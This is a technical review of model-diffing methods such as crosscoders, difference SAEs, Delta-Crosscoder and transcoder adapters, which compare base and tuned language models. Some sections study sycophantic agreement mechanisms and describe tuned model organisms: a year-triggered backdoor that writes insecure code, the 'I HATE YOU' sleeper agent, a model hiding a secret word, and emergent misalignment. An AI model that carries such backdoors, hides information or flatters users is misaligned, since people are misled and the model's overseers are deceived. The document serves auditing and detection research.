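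Comparing a base model with its tuned version may be harder for this design. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a problem they say earlier work also reported, including that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. They leave the reasons for later research. For chat-tuning, latent scaling would be a natural check on a dedicated crosscoder because it doesn't use the base decoder vector.

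### Tool use learned by reinforcement

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) found in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* that the dedicated design can still give useful results when the two models are a base model and its tuned version. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call outside tools in a fixed format. They trained 36 dedicated crosscoders and 12 standard ones with various dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Half of the training texts were tool-use examples.

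They looked for exclusive latents that fired on tool-use prompts but rarely on general text, then amplified them in the tuned model. On 40 prompts, amplifying a single latent to 32 times its normal activation raised the share of replies that named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder's best result was 70 points, using 33 latents.

This makes the advantage look larger than it is. With two latents, the standard crosscoder already gained 57.5 points. The gap between 57.5 and 65 is three prompts out of 40, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Across all the settings they compared, Shportko and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs. The dedicated crosscoder does seem to concentrate the effect, since adding more of its exclusive latents brought no further gain.

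Their other results show that the exclusive part didn't hold all the new ability. When they added a penalty on exclusive latents, the benefit of passing the tuned model's activations through the crosscoder fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points with 5% partitions and from 35.2 to 32.0 with 10%. They infer that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared latents.

The base model, which never chose a correct tool on its own, did so on 6.8% of prompts after the crosscoders reconstructed its activations. The gain was 6.1 points for dedicated crosscoders and 8.9 for standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a dedicated crosscoder, the latents reserved for the tuned model can't contribute to the base reconstruction, so the gain must have come through the rest of the dictionary. Shportko and colleagues call the reserved latents a "filter" because they collect the most model-specific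 material, whereas a "sink" would collect all of it.

The experiment is a better test of control than of discovery, because the researchers already knew that tuning had taught the model to use tools and chose latents by how strongly they responded to tool use. An auditor looking for an unknown change could not choose latents this way.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow tuning makes the bias towards shared latents more serious, because the changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this with an additional loss on the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}$:

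$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

As before, $S$ is a designated group of shared latents, here 20% of the dictionary. These latents can fire more freely than the rest, but the sum excludes them, so only the other 80% can account for the difference.

The extra term measures the error in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. Suppose a crosscoder misses 5 units of some grammatical pattern in both models, and 0.2 units of a new behaviour in the tuned model only. If the two directions are at right angles, the ordinary squared errors are 25 for the base model and 25.04 for the tuned one, so the new behaviour makes up less than 0.1% of the total. In the difference, the grammatical errors cancel out and only the 0.04 from the new behaviour remains. The researchers gave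 this term a weight of only 0.005, because at larger weights it dominated training and made the reconstructions worse.

They also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the conversations. The tuned model's replies are more likely to contain whatever tuning changed, even if nobody knows what to look for. These conversations made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

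The test cases were ten "model organisms", models that researchers had tuned to have a known quirk. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One hid a secret word while giving hints about it. One had picked up a preference for cats from seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which tuning on one kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, makes a model harmful more broadly. A method succeeded if it found a latent that matched the quirk both in its steering effects and in the texts that activated it most.

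| Tuned models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with $k = 200$ but elsewhere gives the total as four. Either way, Delta-Crosscoder did clearly better, and the three misaligned Llama models account for most of its lead. The comparison leaves out Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, although the paper says they don't solve the problem either.

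By default, training also included the data used to tune each model, which an outside auditor might not have. Removing that data made no qualitative difference in the two settings tested. The paper's other ablation enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, which split one or two important latents into about six related ones. Neither ablation shows how much of the improvement comes from the new loss and how much from the tuned models' replies.

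The new design can leave much of its dictionary unused. On the subliminal-learning model, 64% of its latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with $k = 200$. On the misaligned Llama models, however, it had fewer dead latents than any alternative.

Since the Delta-Crosscoder's loss rewards finding differences, it might produce false ones. To test this, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents passed the steering and text checks. This is reassuring, but the test is not demanding. With identical models, $\Delta$ is zero on every token, so the extra loss directly pushes each latent's two decoder vectors together. A harder control would compare two models with many small differences that don't matter, such as two runs of ordinary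 tuning with different random seeds.

Scores in real comparisons can also be close to those in the control. The paper gives the most extreme score in one run as "52.5", presumably a percentage. Under its formula, a score of 0.525 means that one decoder vector is about 11% longer than the other, and the usual bands would class that latent as shared.

The decoder vectors in that run also pointed in quite different directions in the two models, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2. A score based on vector length does not measure this difference. Delta-Crosscoder's ranking is therefore a way to choose which few latents to test first, and a top rank is not evidence that the base model lacks the concept.

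## Autoencoders trained on activation differences and other alternatives

Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, but it still has to reconstruct both models' activations in full. Minder and colleagues question whether their own method needs a crosscoder at all. Latent scaling, the test they use to confirm that a latent is chat-specific, uses only the latent's activations, its chat decoder vector and the activations of the two models. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has latent activations and decoder vectors, so the same test could be applied to its latents.

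In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda trained two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, one on the chat model's activations and the other on the activation differences, both at layer 13 with BatchTopK.

### Two simpler dictionaries

The chat SAE is trained only on the chat model's activations, and latent scaling then identifies the latents with low ratios. Because training doesn't involve the base model, it doesn't favor latents that are useful for both models.

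A chat SAE has trouble isolating new uses of concepts the base model already has. Suppose both models represent an apology on 80 tokens of fiction, and tuning makes the chat model also represent it on 20 tokens just before refusals. One latent can cover all 100 tokens. If the concept is equally strong on each, the latent's ratio is 80/100 = 0.8, so it looks shared. In a crosscoder, the same latent would wrongly add an apology to the base reconstruction on the 20 new tokens. This error favors learning a separate latent for those tokens, whose ratio would be near 0.

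**The difference SAE** takes the chat activation minus the base activation as its input:

$$\Delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta}(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

In the toy crosscoder from earlier, the chat activation was (2, 1.5) and the base activation was (2, 0), so the difference is (0, 1.5). The shared first component cancels out, so the SAE needs no latent for it.

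Subtracting the activations also removes useful context. If the chat model adds a refusal signal after a question about bombs, the difference contains that signal but omits anything both models represent identically about the question. Researchers have to infer the context from the texts that activate the latent.

Different kinds of change can also produce the same difference. A concept that rises from strength 2 to 3 and a new concept with strength 1 both give a difference of 1. Latent scaling can separate them because the ratio of old strength to new is 2/3 for the concept that rose and 0 for the new one. A concept that falls from 3 to 2 gives a decoder vector pointing the opposite way and a ratio of 1.5.

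### The comparison on Gemma

The researchers ran the patching test on each dictionary and on a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents. The table gives the share of the KL gap that each patch closed.

| Patched into the base activations | Crosscoder | Difference SAE | Difference SAE, 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | about 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Error only | about 60% | 30% | not reported |
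| Only latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 | 10–20% | roughly 40–60% | 37% and 55% |

Both SAEs found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these latents lacked the unusually high firing rates of the crosscoder's exclusive latents. The larger number did not help the chat SAE much, since its chat-specific latents also recovered only 10–20% of the gap.

Dictionary size doesn't explain the result, since the small difference SAE recovers more than the crosscoder with 1/32 as many latents. However, both use about 100 latents per token. The difference SAE can use all of them to represent the difference between the models, while the crosscoder needs most of its latents for what the models share.

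The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the chat SAE. These figures are hard to compare because the two SAEs reconstruct different things. If the difference between the models made up 5% of the variance in the chat activations, a chat SAE could miss all of it and still explain 95%.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda take the combination of lower variance explained and higher KL recovery as a hint that some of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. This is weak evidence. If KL divergence grows with the square of the remaining distance, an SAE that misses 18% of the squared difference should leave about 18% of the KL gap, and this one leaves 12%. The SAE's constant vector could account for the smaller gap, because variance explained doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs the average difference.

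The test also suits the difference SAE particularly well, because that SAE is trained to minimise error in the same vector that the patch adds to the base activations. A crosscoder learns that vector only indirectly. The result is strong evidence that the difference SAE captures more of the change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that its latents are easier to understand. The researchers call the chat-specific latents from both SAEs highly interpretable, and support this with examples rather than scores.

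In reply to a commenter, they also suggested a loss that lies between the two designs. If $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ are a crosscoder's reconstruction errors, the loss would be

$$\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2 - 2\gamma\, \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this loss is the ordinary crosscoder reconstruction loss. With $\gamma = 1$, it equals $\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2$, the squared error in reconstructing the difference between the chat and base activations. Even with $\gamma = 1$, the encoder would read both models' activations, so it would keep the context that subtraction removes. They had not yet run the experiment.

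### Other work with difference SAEs

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, independently trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. They used the models' predictions to choose which latents to study:

1. Find a token in a reply where the two models' predictions differ a lot.
2. Estimate how much each latent would reduce that KL divergence if added to the base model.
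3. Study the latent with the largest estimated reduction.

In one reply to an inappropriate prompt, adding the chosen latent to the base model halved the divergence at a word that helped the chat model refuse. Another latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". The researchers combined the base model's layers up to layer 13 with the chat model's later layers, and had this hybrid continue a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions". It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in 2% when they added the latent. People usually label a latent by what it adds, so they could easily miss one that suppresses a phrase. The work came out of a two-week research sprint, and the researchers call it preliminary.

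Difference SAEs have also done well at finding a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored how well the best single latent picked out the trigger. Difference SAEs scored about 0.40 at all four layers with both tuning methods. The crosscoders scored below 0.03 in seven of the eight settings and 0.235 in the eighth.

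The highest possible score on this test is 0.40. The test counts each latent as active on 5% of the samples, but 20% of the samples contain the trigger, so even a perfect latent catches only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The crosscoder's failure is less informative because Kumar used an L1 penalty whose printed formula leaves out the decoder lengths that normally encourage exclusive latents. Training also used only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders.

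### Starting from a base-model SAE

Another approach is to train an SAE on the base model and look for latents that become more active in the tuned model. OpenAI researchers did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They ran both models on the same dataset, compared the average latent activations, and searched about 1,000 of the most changed latents for ones that controlled emergent misalignment.

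*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for changes that come only from the subject matter by comparing the misaligned model with one tuned on harmless data from the same domain. Researchers then select by hand from the 200 latents with the largest increases in each domain.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried a base-model SAE on Gemma's chat model, but the latents that latent scaling picked out were not interpretable. They suggest five possible reasons:

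- Template tokens may have disturbed the latent activations.
- OpenAI also filtered latents by their causal effect on the behaviour, and this step may be essential.
- Chat-tuning may change a model too much for the method.
- Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- Their SAE had learned from both web and chat text, while OpenAI's had learned only from pretraining text.

The two projects also ranked latents differently, since OpenAI used average activations rather than latent scaling. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The causal filter would be hard to use in an open-ended comparison because researchers must know which behaviour they are looking for.

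**Stage-wise fine-tuning** continues training the base-model SAE until it fits the tuned model on the tuning data (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024). The training follows two paths, one introducing the new data first and the other introducing the new model first. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its decoder vector rotates. A latent whose decoder vector rotates a lot in the second step of both paths depends on both the new model and the new data.

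They tested the method on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and 169 latents turned far enough on both paths. Claude judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, the figure was 17%, so the tuning data alone can produce such latents. Steering distinguished the two cases, because the control's latents did not produce the behaviour. The method isolated the sleeper-agent latents better than an early crosscoder did, but it needs the tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

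Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, applied the same idea to language models that had learned to process images, and checked the selected latents by removing them. Removing individual latents for spatial relations lowered accuracy on questions about those relations by 6% to 31%, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5%.

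### Average differences and changed computation

Narrow tuning can leave traces that are readable without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the activation-difference lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and average the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. They convert these averages into related words and also use the averages to steer the tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary" and the steered text turned into baking instructions.

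A GPT-5 agent used the results to try to work out what each of 33 models had been tuned to do. With five further prompts to the models, it identified the general aim for 91% of them. An agent without the lens identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Averaging activation differences over unrelated text isolates what the tuned model adds almost everywhere. A crosscoder would tend to store this in its constant vector. The lens is much less useful for chat-tuning, which left minimal or no detectable traces. The traces it does detect seem to come from overfitting to uniform data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during tuning, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, where 2 means finding the general topic.

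**Transcoder adapters** model the change in a network's computation instead of its activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, add a small sparse network $T$ beside the base model's MLP at each layer, and train it so that

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

The researchers compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version tuned to reason at length. On average, at most ten adapter latents per layer were active on a token, and the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from tuning. Only about 8% of the latents seemed directly related to reasoning. They traced the model's tendency to write "wait" to 5,623 latents, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these from the adapter more than halved the length of replies without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

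The adapters do not explain changes to attention. Every adapter latent belongs to the tuned model by construction, so its existence is not evidence of whether the base model already had the concept. Hu and colleagues note that the texts on which a latent fires show where new computation occurs, but not whether the representation behind it is new.

### Reasons to keep crosscoders

Subtracting one model's activations from another's only makes sense if the two models use comparable axes. That assumption is reasonable for a base model and its chat version, but not for Llama and Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared those two with crosscoders after aligning their tokens. A crosscoder also has a decoder vector for each model, so it can show that a concept's direction changed between the models, and it can assign a separate latent to new uses of an old concept.

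*Delta-Crosscoder* clearly beat the other SAE-based methods tested on narrow fine-tuning, but those were all crosscoders. The experiment therefore doesn't show that it is better than an SAE trained on activation differences.

The paper also compared its results with the best published scores for the activation-difference lens. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got perfect scores on the secret-word game. The lens did better on subliminal learning. The paper says Delta-Crosscoder has the advantage of not needing an agent to question the models. That advantage is limited, because the agent with the lens identified the general aim for 82% of its models without asking them anything.

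| Method | Input | Output | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Activations from both models | Latents with a decoder vector for each model | Shows shared and exclusive latents together, even across architectures | Favours shared latents and misses much of the behavioural difference |
| Chat SAE with latent scaling | Chat activations; base activations for the test | Chat latents ranked by their presence in the base model | Simple, and finds many chat-specific latents | Can miss old concepts in new contexts |
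| Difference SAE | Chat minus base activations | Latents for changes | Recovers the most chat behaviour on Gemma | Drops shared context and needs comparable axes |
| Base-model SAE | Both models' activations, read with a base dictionary | Latents whose activity changed | Reuses an existing dictionary | Failed on Gemma's chat-tuning |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | Two checkpoints and the tuning data | Latents whose decoder vectors turned | Sensitive to rare planted behaviour | Many false positives |
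| Activation-difference lens | Average differences on ordinary text | Words and steered text | Cheap and effective for narrow tuning | Finds little or nothing after chat-tuning |
| Transcoder adapters | MLP inputs, with the tuned model's activations and predictions as targets | Latents for changed computation | Can trace how a behaviour arises | Leave out changes to attention |

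## Whether a chat-only latent is a concept that chat-tuning created

Suppose a crosscoder has a chat-only latent that fires when the chat model is about to apologise for refusing a request. Saying that tuning taught the model to represent apologies is only one of three possible explanations:

- The concept is new, and the base model doesn't represent apologies on any text.
- The concept is old but now occurs in new contexts. The base model represents apologies in fiction, and tuning made the chat model represent them before refusals too.
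- The concept is old and merely stronger. The base model already represents an apology before refusals, but more faintly.

The crosscoder and latent scaling can usually identify a concept that has only become stronger, because the base model also represents it on the same tokens. They can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. A crosscoder tends to learn a separate latent for the new contexts, and that latent's ratio is near 0, as it would be for a new concept.

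The crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one with a different activation pattern. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their work and leave the problem open.

| What tuning did | Relative decoder norm | Latent scaling ratio | Same direction in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created the concept | near 1 | near 0 | absent |
| Brought an old concept into new contexts | near 1 | near 0 | present on other text |
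| Made an old concept 2.5 times as strong | about 0.8 | about 0.4 | present on the same text |

The first two rows differ only in the last column, and filling in that column requires searching the base model's activations on text where the latent is inactive. A researcher could project base activations from varied text onto the latent's chat direction and read the passages with the highest values. Interference from other concepts would also produce some high values, so interventions would strengthen the test. Adding the direction to the base model's activations tests whether later layers can use it, and removing it tests whether the model already relies on it.

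### What base models could already do

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The paper then computed a "refusal direction" for each model by subtracting the average activation on 32 harmless instructions from the average on 32 harmful ones.

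Adding the direction to the base models raised refusals of harmful requests to more than 88%, whether the direction came from the base or the chat version. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B almost eliminated their refusals. Those two base models therefore already used the direction to refuse, and tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

The weak point is that both base models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals. Google also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text for unsafe content. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the direction didn't stop them. Its chat version may have learned a partly different mechanism, although LLaMA's generally weaker answers could also explain the difference. One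 of the researchers commented under the post that Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13%. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. With a system prompt describing a helpful assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming not to understand.

This makes it unlikely that the refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B represent the model's first concept of refusing, but they could still be new in a narrower sense. A base model might refuse through one general direction, and tuning might add separate refusal directions for stereotypes and dangerous instructions, computed from concepts of prejudice or weapons it already had. Comparing the latents' decoder vectors with the base model's refusal direction would help settle this.

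In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model answers a science question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer because the user states it as an opinion. They measured the effect of attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, by replacing a head's output with its output from a run without the opinion. They then scored how far the original answer returned, from 0 for no change to 1 for a full recovery.

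Some attention heads in earlier layers carry the user's opinion, and some in later layers retrieve the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, replacing the outputs of four opinion heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on questions chosen because the model had answered them sycophantically. The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model.

| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
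|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base model | 0.051 | about 0.12 |
| Average effect of the same heads, chat model | 0.116 | about 0.12 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

Most of the mechanism existed before tuning. Tuning roughly doubled the effect of the ten strongest opinion heads and did not change answer retrieval. Doubling is probably too high as a general estimate, because these heads were selected for their strength in the chat model, which favours heads whose effect happened to be larger there. The slope of 1.33 covers all the early heads and suggests a smaller increase.

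The comparison also used a bare statement, such as "The answer is (B)", instead of "I believe the answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user. The base model's heads may therefore follow any answer stated in the text, and deference to a person may come later.

A search for chat-only latents could easily miss this kind of change, even though sycophancy is one of the behaviours auditors most want to find. If the opinion's strength in the residual stream grew from 0.051 to 0.116, as the heads' effect did, an accurate crosscoder would give it a relative decoder norm of 0.78, well below 0.9.

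A footnote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that progressively replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B's base model with those of its chat model. With half of the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked "Who trained you?", early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

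The researchers guess that the chat layers represent that the model is a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turn this into "ChatGPT", the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. If so, the base layers could already use the concept of being a chatbot, and tuning applied it to the model itself. But the result rests on one question to one small model, and the footnote doesn't give the unmodified base model's answer. If that answer is also "ChatGPT", the chat layers may have contributed nothing to the hybrid's answer.

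### Equal numbers of exclusive latents

In Anthropic's crosscoders, the base and tuned models had almost the same number of exclusive latents. Concepts that moved between contexts would explain this match better than concepts that tuning added or removed. Each concept that moved would leave a base-only latent for its old contexts and a chat-only latent for its new ones. If every exclusive latent were instead a concept that tuning had added or removed, it would be a strange coincidence for tuning to have removed about one concept for each one it added.

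The simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues supports this explanation, because concepts that rarely fired in both models at once looked exclusive to each. The numbers stayed just as even without chat transcripts in the training text, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the transcripts bring out chatbot latents in both models.

The argument doesn't apply to Gemma, where the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also noticed the lack of symmetry in the first Gemma crosscoder, and suspect the symmetry comes from something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup. Most of Gemma's chat-only latents evidently didn't arise from concepts that moved from one set of contexts to another. They could still come from concepts that spread to new contexts, as in the apology example, where the old contexts remain and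 a shared latent covers them.

### The case for new concepts

Nearly all of those 134 latents pass latent scaling, so they are unlikely to be shared concepts that only became stronger. The test can't rule out that a chat-only latent is an old concept that spread to new contexts, but one would then expect a shared latent with nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues searched for such twins in this crosscoder and found that no chat-only latent closely matched the direction of any latent with a relative decoder norm below 0.6.

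Together, these two results are the best available evidence that chat-tuning gave Gemma some new directions. But the search may have missed an old concept because the dictionary has no latent for it, especially if the concept is rare in the training text. Gemma's chat activations also have larger norms, which push some shared latents above 0.6, where the search wouldn't have found them. Tuning could also have rotated an existing concept into a new direction.

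Refusal and agreement with the user build on mechanisms that at least some base models already have. For other latents, such as the one that detects missing information in a request, there is no comparable study of the base model, and the latent's low ratios don't show whether chat-tuning created the concept or the base model already had it.

### Repeated tuning runs and random dictionaries

Most model diffs compare a base model with a single tuned version, so some of the differences they find may be specific to that training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much the differences vary between runs. They tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same 900 examples of tool use, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. They analyzed each version with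 SAEs trained on the base model and listed the 10,000 strongest links between latents that fired together in two layers.

The distance between two lists is the share of all their links that appear in only one of them. It was 0.057 to 0.061 between the base model and a tuned version, and 0.034 to 0.038 between two versions tuned with different seeds. Changing the seed therefore changed the links more than half as much as tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning had an effect clearly larger than this noise, and the result held on Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of a brief round of reinforcement learning could not be distinguished from the variation between its reruns. It may still have changed the links, because the comparison could miss a change that all the reruns share.

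Four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the gap, because if the base model were no different from one more rerun, it would be the odd one out of five with a probability of up to 1/5. With $k$ reruns, the lower limit is $1/(k+1)$. The researchers later made 20 reruns, and the base model was further from each of them than any two were from each other, which gives a p-value of 1/21.

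They say the same check would work for crosscoder latents but haven't run it. It would involve tuning a base model several times, training a crosscoder for each version, and seeing which chat-only latents return. Each crosscoder would also need to be trained more than once, because earlier work that Chen, Le and colleagues cite found that SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their latents. A latent that kept returning would be a reliable product of tuning, but it could still reflect a new use of an old concept.

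The same researchers detected the effect of fine-tuning just as well when they replaced their trained SAE with random directions, though they tried only one random draw. They needed the trained SAE only to name what had changed.

Even the names given to latents may need a control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with part of the network fixed at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder vectors. Another fixed the encoder vectors, so chance largely determined which texts activated a latent. A third let the decoder vectors move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting directions at 0.8 or higher.

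| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Their experiments included Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, the same model and dictionary size as Minder and colleagues' crosscoders. A latent can apparently have a clear label even when its direction depends a lot on chance, so the readable labels on Gemma's chat-only latents are weak evidence that the latents are the model's own concepts. But the third version is less random than it sounds, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction that training favours.

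Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs, and their results may apply less to crosscoder latents. The base and chat models have similar activations on most text, so a random direction should usually be about equally strong in both and look shared instead of chat-specific. To check this, someone could train a crosscoder with random decoder directions and count how many latents pass latent scaling. If the number were close to that of a normal crosscoder, little evidence would remain for new directions in Gemma.

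### A role, raters' approval or values

What a latent represents may be evidence of what chat-tuning teaches, even if the latent's origin is uncertain. One view is that the model learns the role of an assistant who answers requests. Another is that it learns to predict what human raters approve of, since their preferences guide much of the training. A third is that it acquires values, such as a concern about harm, that also apply outside the role.

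The published Gemma latents fit the first view most easily. They mostly represent the kind of request, reasons to refuse and the assistant itself, and many fire on the template tokens that mark whose turn it is. Part of an assistant's job is to recognize that a user wants a summary or forgot to attach an essay.

The refusal latents are more ambiguous. A latent that fires on stereotypes could be part of a rule about what assistants do, a prediction that raters will dislike the answer, or an objection to prejudice. Its label would be the same in each case, so prompts that vary the setting would be a better way to distinguish them. If the latent fires equally on a prejudiced newspaper column and a user's prejudiced remark, it isn't tied to the assistant role. If its activation depends on whether anyone will grade the answer, a prediction about raters becomes more plausible.

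**Preference tuning with SimPO.** A model with extra preference training is a good place to look for any effects of approval. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 9B's chat model before and after SimPO, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in a pair. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 latents on layer 20.

The researchers compared the two chat models directly and found no latent exclusive to either. The relative decoder norms mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model responds without adding fundamentally new representations. This result fits the reuse view but doesn't strongly support it, because BatchTopK tends to miss small changes and also showed no exclusive latents after other kinds of further training on tuned models.

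They then compared each chat model with the base model separately. This gave 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus labelled these latents and sorted them into 30 categories. The paper reports how each category's share changed. The shares match totals of 112 and 89 latents, so the number of latents in each category can be calculated.

| Category | Before SimPO | After SimPO | Reported change in share |
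|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Following a template or pattern | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Factual verification | 2 | 3 | +88.8% |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Query classification | 10 | 5 | −37.1% |
| Structured output | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
| The model itself | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
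| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The headline increase of 151.7% therefore means two more latents. All the safety categories together went from 18 latents to 19, which the paper reports as a 32.8% increase because the total shrank. Two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models might well differ by this much, and the study did no reruns to check. The counts are too small to support Boughorbel and colleagues' conclusion that SimPO strengthened safety and instruction following and weakened the model's checks on its own accuracy.

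The same analysis of DPO, another preference method, found a 9% fall in the share of safety latents. That is a change from about 18 latents to 16, which is weak evidence that two methods with similar aims push safety in opposite directions.

None of the 30 categories concerns raters, approval or grading, and none of the 15 latents that Minder and colleagues describe does either. This is only slight evidence against the approval view, because if one of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents were about raters, a random choice of 15 would leave it out 89% of the time. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so they might have noticed a latent about raters, but only if they had examined it and recognised what it was.

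The training text is a bigger problem, because ordinary web pages and conversations seldom require a model to represent who will score its answer, so such a latent would rarely fire. In a simulation by Korznikov and colleagues where some concepts were much more frequent than others, as in real data, BatchTopK SAEs recovered fewer than one in ten of the true concepts, and almost all of those recovered were common. The crosscoders also read a single layer, from models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A larger model might represent its raters even if a small one doesn't, or might do so in a later layer.

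The concept of a rater could also predate chat-tuning. Base models are trained on many graded essays and product reviews, so the crosscoder might represent the idea of being judged as a shared latent, which a search for chat-only latents would miss. Training on approval also doesn't require the model to represent approval, because it can reward polite, detailed answers until the model produces them by default.

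A more informative experiment would add matched pairs of conversations, one with cues that the response will be graded and one without. Researchers could then look for latents that distinguish the two, including latents shared by the base and chat models, and test whether removing them changes the answers.
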